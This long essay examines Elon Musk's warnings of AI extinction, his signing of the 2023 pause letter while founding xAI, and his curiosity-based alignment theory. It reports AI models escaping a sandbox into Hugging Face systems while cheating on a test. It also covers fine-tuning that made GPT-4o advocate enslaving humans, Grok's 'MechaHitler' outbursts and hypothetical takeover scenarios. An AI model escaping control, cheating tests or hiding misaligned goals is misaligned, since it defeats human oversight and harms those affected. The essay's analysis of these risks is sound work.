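# Elon Musk's warnings of human extinction from AI, and the conduct and politics of xAI

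## What Musk has said about extinction, and how xAI came to exist

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Since 2023 he has also run xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. For more than a decade he has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on their most powerful systems, and in 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the companies building such systems.

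Musk's own company, xAI, has released new models quickly, and critics call its published safety documents thin. He also used his money and influence to support the return to the White House of Donald Trump, whose administration set out to deregulate AI.

This may be hypocrisy, but people who fear the same catastrophe can disagree completely about what would cause it. Someone who thought that one company monopolising AI was the most likely cause of disaster could start a rival company with a clear conscience. Whether Musk's warnings, xAI's conduct and Musk's politics follow from one view of the danger depends on what he thinks the danger is, and he has described it in several ways.

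### Two ways for AI to do harm

A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. The term comes from computer security. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how much threat models for AI can differ.

In July of that year OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to cheat on an internal test. This is a small instance of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

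The other case is malicious use, in which the model follows the instructions of a user who intends harm. Zach Lewis, the head of information security at a health sciences university in St. Louis, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI lets people who know little about coding carry out cyberattacks. In the worst versions of malicious use, the user wants a biological weapon.

The remedies overlap only partly. A developer guarding against a model that escapes needs stronger isolation, constant monitoring, a working off switch and training that makes the model do as its developers intend. That training doesn't stop the hacker, who benefits from an obedient model. A developer can guard against the hacker by screening its customers, teaching the model to refuse certain requests or withholding the model, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes.

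Laws divide in a similar way. If strangers can first misuse a model when it is released to the public, a government test just before release is well timed, and criminal law can deter some of them. But OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test. A law meant to address such cases has to cover work inside the laboratory, because a test just before release may come too late.

### From the demon to the percentages

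In 2014 Musk said that people developing AI were "summoning the demon". The line was still in circulation twelve years later, when TechRadar ran it as a quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). It is a crude but recognisable threat model in which people call up something they cannot control, even if nobody involved is malicious.

He was more explicit in a 2018 television interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises. He argued that digital intelligence would come to far exceed biological intelligence, and that humans would have to merge with machines to survive the "existential threat". He complained that people worried more about name-calling than about whether AI would destroy humanity. His remedy was Neuralink, the brain-implant company he had founded, and he still describes its purpose as AI safety through a "symbiosis" of humans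 and AI.

At the Abundance Summit conference in March 2024, Musk said of AI that there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. He said he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the best-known commentators on AI risk. According to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*, Musk did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

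He repeated the figure in October 2024 at the Future Investment Initiative, a business summit in Riyadh, but for a vaguer outcome. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quoted him as saying that AI was most likely going to be great, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance "that it goes bad".

Musk gave his starkest warning in March 2025, when Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked him on a podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within five to ten years, as quoted in The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. In The Singju Post's transcript, he then told Cruz to think of the glass as "80 to 90% full" and said the likely outcome was extreme prosperity for all. A few minutes earlier, he had forecast billions of humanoid robots, a product Tesla is trying to build.

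Musk gave what seems to be his latest figure in 2025 as well. At an event called X Takeover, he put the chance of an "awesome" future at 80 or maybe 90 per cent, and the chance of something like the film *Terminator* at about 10, according to *Elon Musk*, an entry in PolitiQuote's archive of politicians' filmed remarks.

Musk's shifts between 10 and 20 per cent mean little, because the event he attaches the number to keeps changing. Sometimes it is the end of humanity, and sometimes it is AI "going bad", which could include outcomes that people would survive, such as a dictatorship that runs on AI surveillance. He gave a deadline only to Cruz. The deadline matters because a 10 to 20 per cent chance spread evenly over ten years is a chance of roughly one to two per cent every year, starting now. He has never shown a calculation, and the figure, which he partly borrowed from Hinton, is best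 taken as a report of how worried he is.

If the full part of the glass is extreme prosperity and the empty part is annihilation, the two add up to 100 per cent and leave no room for anything in between. A terrorist attack with an engineered virus that killed ten million people would fit in neither part. Musk did the same thing in April 2026, when he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all" and offered *Terminator* and *Star Trek* as the two possible outcomes. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, called this a "relatively binary vision". It leaves hardly any place for malicious use, at least in the remarks that made headlines.

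### "Not zero"

Musk did not repeat his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent in an interview published on 23 July 2026, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked whether he had changed his view. He replied that there was still a risk from AI and robots, and "it's not zero", but he had decided to "look on the bright side". When she asked again whether the figure still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe. In the summary accompanying CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk "still sees" a chance of 10 to 20 per cent, but only Minton Beddoes mentions the number in the exchange itself.

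The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2026) read the interview as leaving Musk's old fear in place, which seems right. His optimism wasn't new either, since he had been telling audiences since 2024 that a wonderful outcome was the most likely one. Fortune (2026) overstated that optimism when it wrote in August that Musk had "consistently painted a utopian picture" of AI's future, because he had also said on a senator's podcast that humanity faced a one-in-five chance of annihilation.

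Musk now sounded resigned. He told Minton Beddoes that he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". Three years earlier he had signed a letter asking for a pause. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". It does, since he sells both AI and robots, but that doesn't show whether his optimism is sincere. He also told the magazine that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day.

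He wanted the leading companies to hold a call every week or so about safety and security, and to inspect each other's models before release. Six big developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show each other unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that xAI is not a member.

Two later reports could be mistaken for new estimates. On 9 September 2026 Cruz told the hosts of the television programme *The View* that Musk had given him odds of 10 to 20 per cent. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dated that conversation to January, but Cruz was recalling the podcast of March 2025. On 1 December Musk gave an interview to the American magazine *Tablet*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) reports that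 he listed uncontrolled AI, natural disasters and world war as threats to humanity. The headline of Sina's Chinese account, *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), repeats the familiar phrase that the chance of AI running out of control and destroying humanity is not zero.

In July, Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. Musk thought it unlikely that they would still be in control. He said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that the gap between AI and people would then be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees, which nobody expects to be in charge.

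Most people who worry about extinction treat loss of control as the disaster, or as the last step before it. Musk expects humans to lose control, but he puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent and still thinks things will probably go well. If that is his considered view, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the AI is like once nobody can overrule it, and safeguards meant to keep people in charge can only delay that loss of control. This position is coherent but alarming, and it would make the character of the AI that xAI builds matter more than almost any safety procedure around it.

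### OpenAI and the quarrel with Larry Page

Musk's first big attempt to do something about the danger was to help found OpenAI. By his account, it began with a conversation in 2015 with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning a person who puts human beings ahead of the digital minds that may come after them. Roytburg reported that Musk told the court in April 2026, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Musk gave this account in a lawsuit where having founded OpenAI for the good of humanity helped his case.

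Musk set up OpenAI that year as a nonprofit with Sam Altman, now its chief executive. The two had spent weeks discussing their fear that giant profit-seeking companies, above all Google, would come to control AI. Musk says Google had more or less a monopoly on AI at the time, and he calls OpenAI a counterweight to it.

This introduces another threat model, in which the harm comes from who owns the technology. An owner with no competitors and no particular attachment to the human species builds the world's most powerful AI, and nobody is in a position to object. Starting a second laboratory is a sensible response to that threat, but a much worse response to an AI that escapes control, because two laboratories in a race have less time to be careful than one without rivals. Musk has more or less conceded this. In *Elon Musk on AI* he says that creating OpenAI, from which the founders of Anthropic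 later split off, had knock-on effects that accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention".

The partnership lasted about three years. By 2017 the founders had realised that advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise, and they discussed adding a for-profit arm. Musk, who had donated at least $38 million, wanted to be chief executive with majority control. He lost the struggle for control with Altman and left the board in 2018. According to OpenAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in 2024, he left because he disagreed with the other founders and wanted to build a competing AI company inside Tesla.

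### xAI and its changing names

Musk says he declined to take part in AI for years afterwards, but in 2023 he founded xAI. He usually justifies this by saying that AI is coming whatever he does, so he may as well join in and influence it. By October 2024, xAI had raised $6 billion that year at a valuation of $24 billion, and was reportedly in talks for a round that would value it at about $40 billion. In the same weeks, Musk told the audience in Riyadh that AI might go bad.

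In March 2025 xAI merged with X (formerly Twitter), which Musk already owned. Musk's SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026 and later sold shares to the public. On 6 July the AI unit was renamed SpaceXAI. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 4 October Musk agreed, in reply to a user on X, to change the "AI" in the name to "SI". Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date for the name change.

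Musk has stayed in charge throughout. He holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX, according to The Economist, and defends this control as a way to keep the company on course for Mars even when that reduces short-term profit. Other shareholders therefore can't outvote him if he wants xAI to spend more on safety or release its models later.

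## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI models. Musk signed it. He had registered a new AI company in Nevada thirteen days before the letter appeared, and by November the company had a chatbot. People have called this hypocrisy ever since, and the charge is easier to check than most because the letter has specific terms.

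### What the signatories asked for

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange a pause quickly.

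Work below that ceiling could continue, including research and sales of existing products. The labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that any system built to the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked lawmakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

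"Pause Giant AI Experiments" warned mostly about loss of control. It described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also warned about propaganda and lost jobs, but did not mention terrorists or hackers. It said that decisions about whether to take such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", though Musk, who signed it, was one himself.

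Ben Parr, who writes the newsletter *The AI Analyst*, complained that the letter contained no way to measure how "powerful" a model is. It also contained no method for verifying that a lab had stopped. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed the total amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, without naming a figure. It described the pause's target as "a very small pool of actors".

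In January 2015, after the institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). He was also one of its advisers. Still, the evidence suggests that he did not have the letter written for him. By the institute's account, its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and everyone else first heard of it when asked to sign. The institute also did not depend on Musk's money by then. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, its largest donor "by far" is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a major gift in 2021. The institute now refuses donations from companies trying to build human-level AI, and gives Musk's company as an example.

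### From a Nevada filing to Grok

The company's registration is dated 9 March 2023. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that the filing named Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, his personal wealth manager, as secretary. In counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Birchall had earlier registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies for him, in September 2017, while Musk was demanding control of a for-profit OpenAI.

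Musk didn't announce the new company in March. When Kahn (2023) covered the letter for *Fortune* on March 29, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk. The institute's list of prominent signatories identifies Emad Mostaque as head of Stability AI and Connor Leahy as head of Conjecture, both AI companies, but it lists Musk as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, with no mention of his new AI company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report from the 2026 trial, reports that Musk signed the letter before incorporating the company, but the filing date rules that out unless he signed well before publication.

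In April, Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) repeated a report that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train large models. Data Center Dynamics put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars and said it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter had paid. Both outlets relied on a single *Business Insider* article, whose anonymous sources described a project at Twitter. The purchase is therefore decent evidence that Musk was preparing to train a language model within weeks of the letter, but weaker evidence about xAI.

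He launched xAI publicly on 12 July, arguing that an AI that sought to understand the universe would be safe for humanity. On 3 November the company announced Grok and opened it to a limited number of users in the United States.

### Whether xAI broke the terms

The six months, counted from the letter's publication, ended on 22 September. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company trained Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data), after its July launch. It developed Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot, over the four months before the announcement, and called the result "the best we could do with 2 months of training". If those two months ran up to the release, training of Grok-1 began about three weeks before the six months ended.

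Neither model was more powerful than GPT-4. xAI published these scores itself, in per cent:

| Test | Grok-0 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8k) | 56.8 | 62.9 | 92.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 65.7 | 73.0 | 86.4 |
| Writing short Python programs (HumanEval) | 39.7 | 63.2 | 67 |
| Harder school mathematics (MATH) | 15.7 | 23.9 | 42.5 |
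| Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, May 2023 | 37 | 59 | 68 |

The exam result is the most trustworthy in the table because the exam was published after xAI had collected its training data. Questions from the other four tests were available online, so a model could have picked them up in training. xAI's staff marked the exam by hand and gave Grok-1 a C and GPT-4 a B. Grok-1 also ranks below GPT-4 by the institute's measure, computation, since xAI wrote that GPT-4 had used significantly more data and computing power. xAI's admission that Grok-1 was weaker is believable because a company announcing its first product has good reason to flatter it.

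xAI complied with the letter's wording. It trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months, and the signatories hadn't asked anyone to stop hiring, buying chips or founding companies. But xAI deserves little credit for this, because it was new and couldn't yet build a more powerful model, and there is no sign that it held back.

It is also unclear whether the letter bound Musk at all. Its signatories wanted the leading labs to stop together, and no lab stopped. Someone can support a treaty against a weapon without promising to disarm alone, and by the same logic a signatory could keep training models once the collective pause had failed. Musk argued roughly this in court in 2026. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he hadn't disclosed xAI when he signed, he answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other names on it. That is a fair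 reply to an accusation of breaking a promise, but it doesn't explain why he kept quiet about the company.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made a more generous version of the argument in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted. He thought Musk obviously wanted a pause but felt obliged to "stay in the game" until there was one. Tegmark had just explained why the heads of the big labs couldn't stop alone: competitors would overtake the company, and someone less cautious would replace its chief executive. This explanation works for OpenAI or Google but works badly for Musk, who could have chosen not to compete, since in March 2023 his company had no product, no position to lose and no other director to replace him.

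Musk's founding of xAI is harder to reconcile with the letter's purpose. The signatories wanted a step back from "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Another well-funded laboratory adds a competitor to that race and makes an agreement between the "key actors" harder to reach. xAI used the post introducing Grok to recruit for its "next jump in model capabilities", which would need training runs on tens of thousands of chips. By August 2024 its Grok-2 was ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4, on a public leaderboard.

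The dangers xAI described also differed from those in the letter. Its announcement mentions catastrophe once, in a promise to work towards safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use", a kind of harm the letter had not addressed. Some of the research xAI proposed does bear on control, such as using AI tools to help people check a model's work. But the announcement doesn't mention a race or minds that their makers can't control, both of which were dangers described in the letter Musk had signed eight months earlier.

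### A ceiling that suited a latecomer

Musk's critics have a simpler explanation. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, which had already reached that level, while letting less advanced labs keep training until they caught up. In March 2023, xAI was starting from nothing. Parr wrote while the letter was still news that it would help Musk build a competitor if "his chief rival" were forced to pause, and he called Musk's motives suspect.

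Two years later, OpenAI alleged in court that Musk had quietly founded xAI and then, days later, "noisily supported" a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else caught up, "most notably Musk". It also alleged that he spent the months before xAI's July launch recruiting researchers with the promise of a rival to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents a few weeks after the letter, saying that Musk was a worried former donor, and didn't mention xAI.

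These are a competitor's allegations in a lawsuit. The dates of the filing and the letter are correct, but "secret" is a slight overstatement, because Parr could already cite a report in *The Information* that Musk was working on a competitor to ChatGPT. The letter's effect also doesn't establish the motive behind it. The institute set the ceiling, and Bengio and Russell, who advised on the text, were university professors who weren't selling a chatbot.

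A six-month pause would not have let xAI catch up with OpenAI. The institute argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. It was answering a question about foreign countries, but xAI's own progress supports the argument, since Grok-1 was still well behind GPT-4 more than seven months after the letter. The pause would still have kept OpenAI from moving further ahead, which would have helped a company starting from nothing considerably. The letter also asked for "at least" six months, so the pause could have lasted a year.

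Musk's defence is that he never expected a pause. At the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June 2023, he said that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He was firmer in November, when he told a user on X the day after Grok's release made the news, "I signed on to that letter knowing it was futile" (Pringle, 2023, *Meet Grok*).

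Musk may well be telling the truth, since plenty of people expected the letter to fail. Hinton objected that if the research didn't happen in America it would happen in China, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem. Tegmark himself said six months later that he hadn't expected the letter to stop the companies. If Musk thought the same in March, he can't have been counting on it to stop OpenAI, and the accusation is much weaker.

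But if Musk knew that nobody would stop, he also knew that signing would not delay xAI's work. His signature then shows that he was willing to recommend a pause, but not that he was willing to give anything up for one. As far as the public record shows, he first made the remark nearly three months after the letter, when it was already clear that the labs were carrying on.

### What would tell the two readings apart

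It is hard to judge Musk's motives from what he did in 2023, because he would have done much the same things whether he was sincere or calculating. He had helped found OpenAI because he feared that Google would monopolise AI. Someone with that fear would see it as a safety measure to pause development so that other companies could catch up with the leader, and also to start one of those companies. OpenAI accused him of supporting a pause that would have helped its competitors, but such a person would want that result.

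Documents from that spring could help show whether Musk was sincere. It would be strong evidence of sincerity if he had told his first recruits or investors that xAI would stop at the level of GPT-4 if a moratorium came. A message describing the letter as a way to slow OpenAI down would strongly suggest the opposite. It would also matter whether he pressed any government for the moratorium that the letter called for if the labs refused to pause. At VivaTech he repeated his call for strong regulation of advanced AI, which is at least consistent with wanting a moratorium, but is much weaker evidence than lobbying for a ban that would have applied to his own company.

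Musk's later conduct is better evidence than either. Someone who wanted only to slow his rivals should lose interest in a pause once it would stop his own best model, while someone who fears the technology should still want one. Musk's support for a slowdown in September 2026 is therefore more informative than his signature in 2023, provided that xAI was by then leading the field or close to it.

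## Truth-seeking as xAI's answer to extinction risk

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause digital superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he would instead build an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity", because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity".

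Musk has repeated this argument for three years with little change. He gave a long version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and a shorter one in October to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in the first episode of Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*. Allen (2026) reported in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* that Isaacson had started the series to press the people building AI about its dangers. Two Chinese outlets, TMTPost (2026) and Huxiu (2026), published translated versions of the conversation.

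### The argument in steps

Musk tends to give the theory in pieces. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Nobody will be able to control an AI that is vastly more intelligent than people, so the future depends on what that AI values.
2. An AI whose developers make it lie, or make it accept claims that contradict each other, can go insane and do terrible things.
3. An AI built to seek the truth and be curious will try to understand the universe.
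4. An AI that is trying to understand the universe will find humanity more interesting than its absence.
5. It will therefore keep humanity alive and want to see it develop.

Musk claims that lying can cause disaster and, separately, that curiosity would give an AI a reason to spare people. Even if he is right about lying, an honest and sane AI might have no interest in people. His theory also assumes, though he seldom discusses it, that developers know how to give an AI a love of truth and could tell whether they had succeeded.

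TechCentral reported from the launch that Musk wanted AI to have curiosity instead of explicitly programmed morality, because "if you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted that remark and agreed with it in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published within days of the launch. He thought that giving AI the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 might permanently end moral progress. But he argued that Musk's alternative wouldn't work, and that it would be bad if it did.

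### Lying and HAL 9000

At the launch Musk called it "very dangerous to grow an AI and teach it to lie", according to xAI's summary, which a forum user reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. His favourite example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from learning what it is, and concludes that it must deliver them dead. Musk told both Patel and Isaacson that the lesson is that we shouldn't make an AI lie.

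The example doesn't fit the claim, because HAL obeys both orders as Musk tells the story, which would be impossible if they truly contradicted each other. HAL lacks an order, or any wish, to keep the crew alive. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, responded to Musk's moral with "Sorry, what?" and read the story as a case of a machine that gives people what they asked for and not what they wanted.

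Musk also talks about AI as if it reasoned from axioms. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), he told an audience of Tesla owners on 10 October 2026 that an AI with contradictory principles will reach conclusions that don't hold, or get stuck. This resembles formal logic, where anyone who accepts both a claim and its denial can prove anything. But language models aren't proof systems. They learn from text that takes both sides of almost every dispute, and they can contradict themselves from one conversation to the next and still work.

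*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers better evidence for Musk's worry than HAL does. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant put security holes in its code without telling the user. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. This wider effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the deception seems to have caused the wider effect.

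The experiment's result is close to what Musk fears, which is that teaching a model to deceive in one narrow respect will change its character everywhere. But this model had learned to harm users secretly, and the experiment gives no reason to think that training a model to be tactful about politics would have the same effect.

Another of Musk's arguments against programmed morality is what he calls the Waluigi problem, after the evil twin of a Nintendo character. He argues that developers must teach an AI what is bad in order to teach it what is good, and that a small push might then flip it from one to the other. Alexander found little evidence for this in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and it refused to say anything nice about Hitler. He added that if the theory were right, a maximally curious AI would also have an evil twin, one that preferred boring moon rocks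 to people. Betley's experiment makes sudden changes of character look more plausible than Alexander allowed, but bad training caused the change there, while Musk's argument is about training a model to be good.

### What truth-seeking leaves open

Musk conflates honesty, accuracy and curiosity. Honesty means saying what you believe, accuracy means believing what is true, and curiosity means wanting to find out more. A good spy is accurate and curious but lies for work. In Musk's theory, only curiosity gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, yet much of his defence of the theory concerns honesty and accuracy. He told Patel, for example, that an AI has to seek the truth to design a rocket, because otherwise the rocket will blow up.

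Patel replied that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had made real discoveries. A future Grok might be just as rigorous about physics and still be something that nobody should want to see gain more power. Musk answered that those scientists were trapped in their system, and gave the example of Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for the Nazis but, in Musk's telling, only wanted to go to the moon. Musk's answer is about von Braun's private beliefs. He concedes Patel's point, because von Braun understood rockets extremely well and still built the ones that hit London.

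*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most people want the truth because it helps them get something else. A poisoner needs accurate chemistry as much as a doctor does. Knowing that an AI cares about getting its facts right is therefore very little help in predicting what it will do with them.

Musk can answer the objection that facts alone can't supply a final goal, because he proposes giving the AI the final goal of understanding the universe. Whether that would be safe depends on what an AI with that goal would do with people.

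### Whether curiosity would protect anyone

Musk usually compares people with rocks. CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* reported that at the launch he compared humanity with all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system, and in 2026 he was still telling Patel that Mars is "kind of boring". Humanity is easily more interesting than those, but a superintelligent AI would have options besides people and rocks. Patel suggested that people are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into.

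Musk's reply was the best argument he has made for the theory. He said that by destroying humanity, the AI would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose both the information that humanity contains and the chance to find out how people might have evolved.

The reply has gaps. Mowshowitz asked why an AI that valued variety wouldn't simply make its robots different from one another. Alexander pointed out that by some definitions random noise is more complex than people. One common measure of complexity is the length of the shortest complete description, and by that measure a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare. The AI also wouldn't need living people to keep the information. Alexander guessed that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run simulations.

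Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that happy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths. Since keeping humans alive would take few resources, as Musk argues, an AI could still spare us if it had a mild preference for keeping people and no better use for the Earth. Such an AI is possible, but it would be far from "pro-humanity".

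Even an AI that found people fascinating might treat them horribly. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Researchers have built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

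Musk prefers to compare humans to chimpanzees. He told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones instead, and he told Isaacson that a superintelligence might similarly leave us alone. In TMTPost's version he added that it probably wouldn't care about us at all, while in Huxiu's he said only that it might not care to rule us. If TMTPost's version is accurate, Musk abandoned the idea that the AI would find us interesting in the same interview in which he defended it. The comparison isn't reassuring in any case, because chimpanzees are endangered even though we find them interesting, and they owe much of their protection to people who want them to live, which is a different motive from wanting to study them.

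Human survival may not be what Musk cares about most. When Patel suggested that AI was the main risk Musk worried about, Musk replied that he wasn't sure it was, and that "the important thing is consciousness". He thought it would be good for intelligence to spread through the universe, "ideally" including human intelligence. He also said he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". Mowshowitz concluded that Musk would prefer humans to survive but is "not all that torn up about it". That is harsh, since Musk kept returning to humanity's future in the interview. Still, his priorities are strange given that he says he helped found OpenAI because Larry Page wouldn't put humans first.

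Musk also said he would tell Grok, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness". He was presumably at least partly joking. But Grok wouldn't need the reminder if curiosity reliably protected people. Musk would be programming a small piece of morality into Grok, and the answer to "whose morality" would be his own.

### Putting the drive into a machine

Alexander's other objection applies even if curiosity would keep us safe. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, rewarding some actions and penalising others. Many different goals can produce the rewarded actions, so developers can't be sure which one the model has learned.

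He imagined an AI that developers reward whenever it seems curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But it has learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and the surest way to get that is to empty the solar system so that there is nothing left to know. In another version, the AI is curious only about things that already exist, and it forbids people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

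Alexander acknowledged that every AI company has this problem, but he thought Musk's plan made it worse. Companies can already sell an AI that follows orders, so they can find its faults while it is still weak. Its owner can also tell it to try being curious and to stop if the experiment goes wrong, whereas an AI that cares only about its own curiosity may not stop.

Musk has a serious reply, which is that he expects people to lose control anyway. He told Patel that if AI becomes a million times more intelligent than people, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". Alexander wanted obedient AI for the time being, so that people could settle the larger questions later with its help. Musk doubts that people will stay in charge long enough to do this. Others reject the choice altogether. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger, who would ban the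 development of superintelligence by international agreement. Musk rules this out because he thinks nobody can stop AI.

If Musk is right that control won't last, knowing how to give an AI the right values becomes far more important, and this is the weakest part of his plan. When Patel asked for xAI's technical approach, Musk described "debuggers", tools that would trace a model's mistake to individual neurons and to the stage of training that caused it, and praised Anthropic's work on them. Such tools would help with almost any plan. But Mowshowitz suspected that Musk wanted to train models against what the tools revealed, which is risky because the training can make a model's bad thoughts harder to detect instead of removing them.

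Musk doesn't oversell his plan. He told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying is better than not trying. That is true, but the other companies are trying something too, so he would have to show that his plan is better than theirs.

### Grok in practice

In July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. The line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

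Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he had tried adjusting the system prompt without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. He proposed training new versions on data from which xAI had removed anything that might contaminate the model's thinking.

A defender of the theory can fairly say that this doesn't refute it. A chatbot that adopts a Nazi persona when its instructions change has no settled interest in the truth, so its behaviour can't show what an AI with such an interest would do. But by then xAI had spent two years trying to build a truth-seeking AI, and the episode is good evidence that it didn't know how. It also shows that a small change in instructions can have wide effects, since the chatbot's personality changed when xAI had asked only for frankness about politics.

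The proposed fix requires someone to decide which data would contaminate Grok, and a model trained only on approved material will reflect the judgement of whoever approved it. Removing bad data is normal and sensible, but on politically disputed subjects it amounts to choosing the answers in advance, which is what Musk accuses other companies of doing.

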